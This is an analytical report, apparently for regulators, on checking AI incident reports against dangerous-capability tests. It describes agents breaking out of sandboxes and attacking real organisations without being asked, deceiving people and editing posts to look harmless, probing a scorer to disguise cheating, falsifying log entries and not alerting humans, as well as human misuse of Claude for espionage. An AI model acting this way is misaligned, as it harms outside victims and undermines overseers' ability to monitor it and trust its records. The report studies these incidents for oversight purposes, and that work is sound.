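| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

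Without Mythos 5, the overall share would have been 1 run in 79, or 1.3 per cent. The 8.2 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model.

It also doesn't show how often these models attack outsiders in public use. The public versions have their classifiers on, and few users give a model a hard hacking task and let it run unattended for a day. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, so nobody knows the transfer factor, which is the rate in real use divided by the rate in the test.

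The intervals are too narrow even as a description of the test, because the Wilson formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Sol's result therefore depended partly on which other models AISI was testing at the time. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt. AISI says the 19 cases were "not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5.

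Related runs provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If, for illustration, the 122 runs provided only as much information as 61 independent runs, the interval for all seven models would widen to between 3.6 and 17.8 per cent. To estimate the right correction, a regulator would need to know which runs had the faulty prompt and which agents had found something another agent had left behind.

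Sources can also appear to conflict because they count different sets of runs. In July Anthropic reported breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500. AISI's share is more than 1,900 times higher. But Anthropic's total covers all the cyber evaluation runs it had reviewed in which Claude could have reached the internet, while AISI's covers one hard challenge on two ranges. A fair comparison would need the number of times each model attempted a particular scenario with internet access.

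A test with too few runs can appear to support a developer's report of no incidents even when the model does misbehave. For example, a model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour in 20 independent runs.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic replied to AISI

OpenAI and AISI agree on almost all the facts. Both say that the classifiers were off, that AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use it. Both also say that these conditions don't reflect ordinary use.

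The two accounts can both be true, but each includes a detail that the other leaves out. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, which makes the agents' behaviour look worse. AISI says that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, which makes the behaviour easier to understand. AISI adds that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

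OpenAI's and AISI's accounts differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI concentrates on how to run such tests safely, while AISI stresses that an agent deceived real people without being told to. The companies' models also did different things. Mythos 5 invented the identities and contacted the maintainers. Sol reused the token, registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though that set-up didn't work. OpenAI can therefore describe its own model's part in milder terms without contradicting AISI.

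Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the actions unauthorised but says that the model was deliberately run without cyber safeguards and with internet access. That matches AISI's account.

One apparent contradiction comes from comparing accounts of different events. Anthropic says in its assessment of the Irregular incidents that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. AISI saw Mythos 5 edit its earlier posts to make them look harmless and offer to collaborate with other agents. But Anthropic explicitly excluded the AISI case from its statement and planned to analyse it separately.

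Press summaries can introduce further conflicts. In *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that OpenAI said its agents had violated internet-access rules. In its own post, OpenAI says the agents had no explicit rules on internet use. A regulator who relied on the article would think OpenAI and AISI disagreed about the instructions.

It is still unclear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people, and AISI calls its evidence mixed. Anthropic has revised its answer to the same question in the Irregular cases. In July it said Claude had mostly believed it was in a simulation. It later concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote about itself. The date of a developer's account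 therefore matters as well as the date of the incident.

### Counting the Irregular incidents

In one of Irregular's tests, models had to steal data from a fictional company. The company's name matched a real domain, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Models from several developers attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all public disclosures after the first one, on 30 July, refer to this same issue and are "not materially separate incidents".

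The first disclosure was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes breaches of three organisations, each in a different fictional scenario. Only one involved the shared name, when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's systems while looking for a target it could no longer reach. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs and four models.

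OpenAI's disclosure on 4 August closely matches Irregular's description of one fictional name, one real website and an accidental internet connection. Irregular doesn't name its customers, but its statement about later disclosures would cover Meta's disclosure too. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* also links Meta's case to Irregular.

Google confirmed in September that Gemini had breached three companies in May. The first had the same name as the fictional target. Gemini reached the other two after web searches for that name led it to login details in public repositories. This looks like the same scenario, but Irregular mentions only one further site that a model reached through published credentials, while Google confirmed two further companies. A regulator could try to resolve the discrepancy by asking Google and Irregular for the companies'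 names.

The table leaves out Anthropic's January incident, whose scenario is unclear.

| Developer | Scenarios | Organisations breached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | name collision and two others | 3 |
| OpenAI | name collision | 1 |
| Meta | name collision, on Irregular's account | at least 1 |
| Google | name collision, judging by the details | 3 |

The last column adds up to at least eight organisations. If all four developers' models breached the company with the shared name, that company is counted four times, and there are at least five different organisations. The same events therefore involve four developers, three scenarios and at least five victims.

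The number of organisations breached depends on how "breached" is defined. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security vendors checking new software. The company counts one breached organisation because the model used only one vendor's credentials to go further. A regulator that counted every system that ran the malicious code would get a much higher number.

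Counting the same evidence more than once makes sources appear to agree independently. Much of the evidence in four developers' disclosures that models attack real companies during tests comes from one badly chosen name and one open connection, so the disclosures are not four independent demonstrations. News coverage can add to the double counting. On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) presented the AISI and Irregular findings together as "more instances", although Anthropic had disclosed its part of the Irregular case five days earlier.

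Public databases can cause the opposite problem by combining several events. The AI Incident Database files all 19 of AISI's unsanctioned actions as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers Anthropic's breaches of three organisations in one entry. A researcher comparing these entries with the original accounts could mistake a difference in counting for missing incidents.

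AISI's separate work on "cheating" could also inflate a count. AISI uses the word for out-of-scope actions in its evaluations and says that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. A model can cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test without affecting anyone outside the test, so these cases don't belong in the same total as attacks on real organisations.

But counting only by scenario would lose useful information. In the name-collision test, Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real but continued each time. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google says Gemini stopped when it realised it had reached real companies. If the logs match Google's account, the two models' behaviour can be compared unusually closely because they faced the same scenario. Regulators should therefore count scenarios to find the number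 of separate test failures, runs to estimate rates, and organisations to find the number of victims.

### What both records should include

A regulator could match an incident report to a test much more reliably if both recorded:

- the exact model version and the dates on which it ran;
- which filters and monitors were active, and whether the model had its usual safety training;
- the tools, running time and internet access, both intended and actual;
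- the full instructions, including any errors in them;
- the number of runs for each model and scenario, including uneventful ones, and any contact between runs;
- what the author counts as one incident, with reference codes for the scenario, the runs and each affected organisation.

SB 53 requires very little of this in an incident report, so a regulator would have to ask follow-up questions to get most of these details. Companies would need to cooperate on the reference codes. Irregular could give each affected organisation a code and pass it to every developer involved, so that regulators could recognise the same victim in several reports without anyone publishing its name.

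## Checking reports against dangerous-capability findings

When an incident report and a test concern the same model under similar conditions, a regulator can check whether the test showed that the model could do what the report describes. If it did, the developer can hardly call the incident unforeseeable. If it didn't, the report may be wrong, the test may have missed something, or a person may have supplied a skill the model lacked.

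### Listing what the incident required

The regulator can start by breaking the incident into steps and noting what the model had to be able to do at each one. For cyberattacks, MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, provides a standard vocabulary in its public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Its entry on one espionage campaign lists reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, moving between machines, collecting passwords, analysing data and sending it out.

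For each step in a reported incident, the regulator needs to know whether the model, a person or ordinary software carried it out, and how the model performed when tested on the skill involved. If nobody tested that skill, the developer can still truthfully say that its tests found no dangerous capability. The regulator should therefore record untested skills separately from tests the model failed.

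A model's test result on the hardest step in a reported incident matters more than its average score. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of a set of hacking challenges but has never managed to move from one machine to another. If the incident report describes the model doing this without help, the report conflicts with the tests despite the high average.

Capability alone doesn't explain an attack that nobody asked for, so in those cases the regulator also needs evidence of propensity.

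The comparison has four possible results, shown here with public cases:

| | Incident reported | No incident reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests found the danger** | Agents that break rules to complete hard tasks, before the Hugging Face breach | Claude Mythos Preview's network attacks; GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks |
| **Tests did not find it** | The GTG-1002 espionage campaign; the flattering GPT-4o update | Agents hiding a large unauthorised operation from their developer |

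A model can appear in more than one cell, because each cell concerns a particular danger. For example, no criminals are known to have used Mythos Preview for a cyberattack, but there are several accounts of it overstepping its users' instructions.

### METR's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

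METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the same total for the May report, so the whole list predates the breach. The cases came from several places:

- 18 from METR's own capability tests;
- 21 from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 involving Mythos Preview;
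- three from an OpenAI blog post;
- two that companies shared anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It graded each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task (overreach) and what it did to avoid detection (deception). In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable its monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

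The list doesn't show how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the ones it considered most interesting after a quick review. To find public cases, it had an AI agent search company documents, so the companies that publish most are likely to look worst. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases, but that may reflect the length of its system cards more than the behavior of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the cases within each severity tier, although seven of the cases were its own. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

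The report still gave developers a useful warning. It identified the pressure of a hard task as the usual cause of overreach, and its examples include breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and using an exploit to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents did both in July during a difficult cyber test. A regulator could therefore reject a claim that nobody could have foreseen this kind of behaviour.

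It would be harder to show that OpenAI should have expected this from the particular models involved. METR assessed the models that companies had in February and March, and only three of the public cases came from OpenAI. The regulator would need to ask what OpenAI's own tests of the later models found.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

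Claude mapped the targets' networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important moves, such as starting an attack or taking data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

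Anthropic doesn't say which model the group used. It detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, when its leading public models were Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, so a regulator would have to check the test results for all three. The system card that Anthropic published for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gives these results:

| What the campaign required | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
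| Exploiting flaws in web applications | solved 12 of 15 challenges | solved 11 of 15 |
| Moving through a network of several machines | solved 2 of 4 | solved 1 of 4 |
| Running a long attack on a network of 25 to 50 machines | generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not tested |
| Sorting stolen data by its intelligence value | no test listed | no test listed |
| Working in groups of agents | no test listed | no test listed |

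There is even less evidence about Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports only a subset of the cyber tests, in which the model solved 18 of 35 challenges compared with 16 for Opus 4. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. The US and UK institutes had tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic considered the improvement in Opus 4.1 too small to justify new government testing.

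Anthropic concluded from these results that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did not have "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". That may have been correct, since GTG-1002 caused no known catastrophe. But in the same system card, Anthropic said one of the dangers it was watching for was skilled attackers using AI to run many operations in parallel. GTG-1002 did something very similar four months after the card came out, though on a smaller scale than the disasters Anthropic had in mind.

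The tests had found many of the individual skills, but Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) notes that the models struggled to keep to a long plan when they met unexpected obstacles. The attackers seem to have worked around this weakness. GTG-1002's software kept track of the attack, decided when to move to the next phase and gave Claude small technical tasks that looked harmless individually. With people approving the key decisions as well, Claude didn't have to manage the whole attack by itself.

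A regulator should therefore compare an incident report with the detailed scores as well as the developer's conclusion. In this case, the conclusion would have suggested that the campaign was unlikely, but the scores show that the model could do much of the work if somebody else organised it.

An outside test would not have added much here. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 65 per cent of 48 challenges, or 31. The category scores in Anthropic's system card also add up to 31, but out of 58. Irregular did the evaluation with Anthropic, so the two documents probably report largely the same results with different totals. A regulator who compared only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the results conflict.

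### The Sonnet 4.5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after it detected GTG-1002's espionage campaign. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that expert testers' feedback suggested the model couldn't conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". The card's cyber chapter doesn't mention the campaign. Six weeks after the release, Anthropic announced that the attacker had used AI to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the campaign, apparently with an older and weaker model.

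The two statements can be partly reconciled. The system card is about attacks that a model carries out from start to finish, whereas GTG-1002's operators stepped in at the most important points. Anthropic had also stopped using a specialised hacking toolkit in its network tests because the models had improved. Sonnet 4.5 had only an ordinary command line and failed to capture anything important on five of the simulated networks, whereas the espionage group had built its own toolkit.

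The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how difficult that work was. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the records. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to verify its results. Anthropic's account was already disputed at the time, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. MITRE's entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it doesn't provide independent support.

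A company that has just caught a state-backed spy ring may also be tempted to exaggerate the model's part, rather than play it down as usual, because it may want the operation to sound formidable. A regulator should therefore ask for the request logs.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar gap appeared earlier, outside cybersecurity. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

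In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that a small group of users had liked the new version of the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the new version anyway. None of its release tests measured flattery.

In this case a test was missing, whereas the tests of Opus 4 did not fully reflect what attackers could do with it. The remedy is also different, because OpenAI needed to measure a behaviour it had overlooked and create a way for testers' informal doubts to delay a release. A regulator checking an incident report should ask for testers' written comments as well as their scores, because the comments may contain the only warning.

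The update would have fallen far short of a critical safety incident under California's law, which didn't exist yet. Users noticed the problem quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations. They would be much less likely to notice that a model had become better at helping somebody attack a power grid.

### What a negative test leaves open

A model that fails a test may still succeed in real use, partly because attackers can try more often than testers do. Anthropic ran each of its network simulations five times. If a model fails all five attempts, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

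Attackers don't need a reliable model if they have enough targets. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into any one organisation, and an attacker uses it against 30. The attacker can expect about three successes, and has a 96 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰) if the attempts are independent. A model that most testers would call unreliable could therefore produce a campaign much like GTG-1002's.

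Elicitation also makes a large difference. Anthropic found that even models several generations old performed impressively when its tests better reflected a motivated attacker's behaviour. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic acknowledged that looser computing limits, better supporting software and repeated attempts might reveal abilities that existing tests had missed.

A negative result can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it. A 2025 test that gave the model only a command line is a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal could do with the same model today.

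Simulated networks can also make attacks look easier than they are. Anthropic notes that its simulations have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a company whose security staff respond. A regulator therefore has to check which parts of the test were easier than the real event and which were harder, rather than assume that tests understate the danger.

Most of these tests also involve a single agent, whereas GTG-1002 ran groups of Claude instances, and many agents cooperated in the Hugging Face breach. A group can divide the work, try several routes at once and share what one member finds. An incident report may therefore be accurate even if it describes a group doing something no single agent had managed in tests.

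Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result, as Anthropic found with Sonnet 4.5.

These weaknesses matter most when tests find nothing and nobody has reported an incident. METR concluded that the agents it studied in early 2026 couldn't hide a large unauthorised operation from a company that was actively investigating. No developer has reported such an operation, but this adds little to METR's finding, because an operation that stayed hidden would not be reported. The absence of reports adds more when the danger is conspicuous, such as a model shutting down a hospital's computers, since the victims would notice.

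### Dangerous findings without a matching incident

Tests sometimes find a serious danger and no known incident follows. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from AISI, describes a clear advance over earlier models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI had explicitly told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which had no active defenders.

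AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the systems of people who use it. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, so the result is evidence of propensity as well as capability.

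OpenAI had already named Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest in its safety framework, on 1 September 2026. The 2025 version of that framework reserves the level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

No public account describes Astra carrying out a supply-chain attack in ordinary use. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models between December 2025 and August 2026. That statement is about people misusing the models, so it doesn't cover incidents in which a model acted without being asked, such as Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project during AISI's July evaluation.

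There are three main explanations for a gap like this: the safeguards worked, few people tried, or somebody succeeded without being noticed. The expected number of known incidents is roughly

attempts × share that get past the safeguards × model's success rate × share of successes that somebody detects.

Very different situations can produce the same expected number, as these invented figures show:

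| | Attempts | Get past safeguards | Model succeeds | Successes detected | Successful attacks | Known incidents expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 30% | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Few attempts | 10 | 100% | 30% | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Poor detection | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |

In each situation there is roughly a one-in-five chance that nobody would know of any incident. A regulator who saw no reports could not tell the situations apart, even though the last involves ten times as many successful attacks.

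Anthropic's models show why the choice of explanation matters. The company attributes the lack of misuse partly to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. That is a reasonable explanation for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

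Limited access is probably the better explanation for the Mythos models' clean record. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Mythos Preview's system card, the classifiers on that model didn't block exchanges either, because only trusted cyber defenders could use it. If Anthropic widened access without adding blocking filters, a regulator could predict very little from the clean record so far.

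OpenAI has used both kinds of protection for Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group can use its full abilities. To judge which protection is preventing harm, a regulator could ask OpenAI how many harmful requests its filters block and how many people have access without them. If the filters block thousands of serious attempts a month, they are probably preventing some harm. If they block almost none, either few people are trying or the filters are missing the attempts.

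Undetected use is the hardest explanation to exclude. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals used a stolen access key to run further attacks for about three weeks. Anthropic can also see only what happens on Claude, so if a group uses another company's model for part of an operation, neither developer may recognise the whole attack.

### Why a positive test doesn't predict harm

A high score can be misleading even before considering safeguards, because the model may have cheated. The more than 100 cheating solutions METR found would have made its agents look more capable if nobody had examined them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI reads transcripts by hand to prevent this and that, as far as it knows, no cheating has gone uncaught in the results it reports. A regulator relying on a developer's score should ask whether anyone read the transcripts by hand.

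A model's real ability may also be of little use to someone who wants to cause harm. This is especially clear in biology, where a model can give advice but a person has to carry it out. In the summer of 2025, Opus 4.1 scored 0.87 out of 1 for designing laboratory protocols in one of Anthropic's virology tests. Such a score suggests, however, that a novice with access to the model might get much further in a laboratory.

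In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

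So few people finished, about four out of 77 and five out of 76, that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. By a simple calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. AI might therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, which suggests that the models gave some help.

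The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has been published. Its results also don't cover trained biologists, who might already have the practical skills and need only the advice. If a developer reports that its model helped someone work on a dangerous pathogen, the regulator should therefore ask what laboratory training the person had. A model with a high score on a written virology test could plausibly have given good advice, but the advice may have been useful only if the person had the skill to apply it.

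## Checking a developer's account against an independent investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox that was meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. Over a thousand agents found a way to communicate, and several hundred of them broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators who worked inside OpenAI have all described the breach, so a regulator can see what an investigation adds to a developer's own account.

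The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent had to use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's designers had included some impossible tasks by mistake, where nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Agents that got stuck on these tasks often looked for ways to cheat.

### What each account added

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an entire attack on it. It later published a forensic timeline covering about 17,600 recovered actions. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) summarises both companies' first disclosures.

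Two longer accounts followed on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, August | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
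| Records used | its own systems; about 17,600 recovered actions | early internal findings | security logs, files the agents left behind, past training and test runs | over 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts; talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Period covered | the attack, until it cut off access on 13 July | the July test | 20 April to 29 July | 26 June to 13 July, but mostly from 7 July |
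| Number of agents | one, in its first disclosure | agents running on two models | no total | about 1,200 on the main message board, about 700 in the attack |
| Stated motive | no access to the agents' reasoning | getting the test's answers | finding solutions to the tasks | mainly learning how the scorer worked |
| Earlier warning signs | no access to OpenAI's alerts | left open | signs from May, alerts on 27 June and 5 July | a compromised internal service on 26 June and its failure on 4 July |

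Hugging Face's evidence helped identify the attacker. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but it concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. By then the attack had been over for a week.

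In its August report, OpenAI also answered a question that Arnold and Llerena had raised in July, which was whether it had seen similar behaviour before:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
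- On 4 July, the agents' activity made an internal software service fail. The next day, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on a rebuilt version of the service. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

OpenAI says the message board's significance was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

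Wijk and colleagues also reported the scale of the attack and the agents' reasons for joining it. They looked at 533 agents that had been on the main message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent took part, although agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. An automated search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did, so a developer can't rely on agents to report each other.

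These figures don't give a rate for the models' propensity to attack. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents but redacted some quantitative details. If 20,000 agents ran, about 6 per cent joined the message board and 3.5 per cent attacked Hugging Face. If 80,000 ran, the shares were about 1.5 and 0.9 per cent. A regulator should ask for the exact number of agents and how long each could work, because OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

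### Differences that come from scope

Hugging Face first described one agent, while the investigators counted about 700, but both descriptions fit the same attack. Hugging Face could see what happened on its servers but probably couldn't tell how many copies of a model were behind it.

OpenAI's August report covers three models, while the independent investigation covers two. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, six days after the period the investigators examined, agents running on a third model used material left from the earlier activity to regain control of OpenAI's internal service. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra, its next flagship, but had different later training. A regulator who read only the independent report would not know that a model from Astra's family had been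 involved.

The two August accounts also give different times for the first post on the rebuilt service's message board. OpenAI gives 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and Wijk and colleagues give about 23:00. The investigators explain that, about seven hours before it posted a message, the agent behind the main board discovered that it could write there and made some test entries. OpenAI probably counted a test entry as the first post.

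The alert of 27 June falls within the investigation's dates, but the investigators' chronology lists nothing between 26 June and the failure on 4 July. They had seen only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps from the interval. OpenAI may have meant only steps that the agents took. For a regulator, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue is among the most important facts in the case, and the only evidence for it comes from OpenAI.

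### Differences that remain

OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the agents' main goal. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, so they no longer needed the answers. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The investigators think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

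The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

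OpenAI's explanation therefore has some basis but seems incomplete. The difference between looking for answers and studying the scorer matters because a developer can prevent the first by keeping the answers out of reach. Studying the scorer is an attempt to make cheating look honest, which is much closer to the deception California's law covers.

The accounts also differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found exposed at about 09:40 UTC on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, and Wijk and colleagues count two. A difference in scope can't explain this, because both accounts describe the same discovery, but the agent's transcript should settle it.

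It is also unclear how many of the tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite the test designers' estimate of 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. The unsolved share should be at least as large as the impossible share, because no model should be able to solve an impossible task. Perhaps models obtained some flags without using the specified flaw, and OpenAI counted those tasks as solved. A regulator would want to know, because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198.

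### Records that the agents falsified

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, recording a command or result that didn't match what had happened. Wijk and colleagues say that every case they found was an obvious, small-scale test, and they found no agent that had used false entries extensively for a further purpose. But their automated search missed several cases that they discovered in other ways, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

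Like the agents in METR's 44 earlier cases, the July agents don't seem to have erased evidence from their logs, although many tried. They did add false evidence.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But the falsified entries appear in transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader that checked for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript they did, which makes this explanation less likely. A regulator could ask OpenAI which logs it meant and compare them with the 96 transcripts.

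The 7 per cent figure is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry. The share of all entries that are false must be far smaller, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even so, an auditor who picked 20 of these transcripts at random would have about a 78 per cent chance of including at least one with a false entry (1 − 0.926²⁰), and might not recognise the entry as false.

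Anyone who relies on logs first has to establish whether the agents could alter them. An auditor can check the logs against the agents' written reasoning and look for places where the two don't match. The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning, and some openly discussed the false output they had just produced. This check works only as long as models continue to write down what they are doing.

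Records held by another organisation offer a better check. A regulator could pick actions from Hugging Face's forensic timeline and look for them in OpenAI's transcripts. An action that appears only in Hugging Face's records might point to a missing or falsified entry in the transcripts. The agents also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so they might have altered its records too, but they would have had to alter both sets consistently to escape notice.

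Records are also less reliable if agents could have changed them before they were copied. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents had regained administrator access to the service that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board, but can't rule it out. A developer could avoid this problem by continuously sending logs to storage that its agents can't reach.

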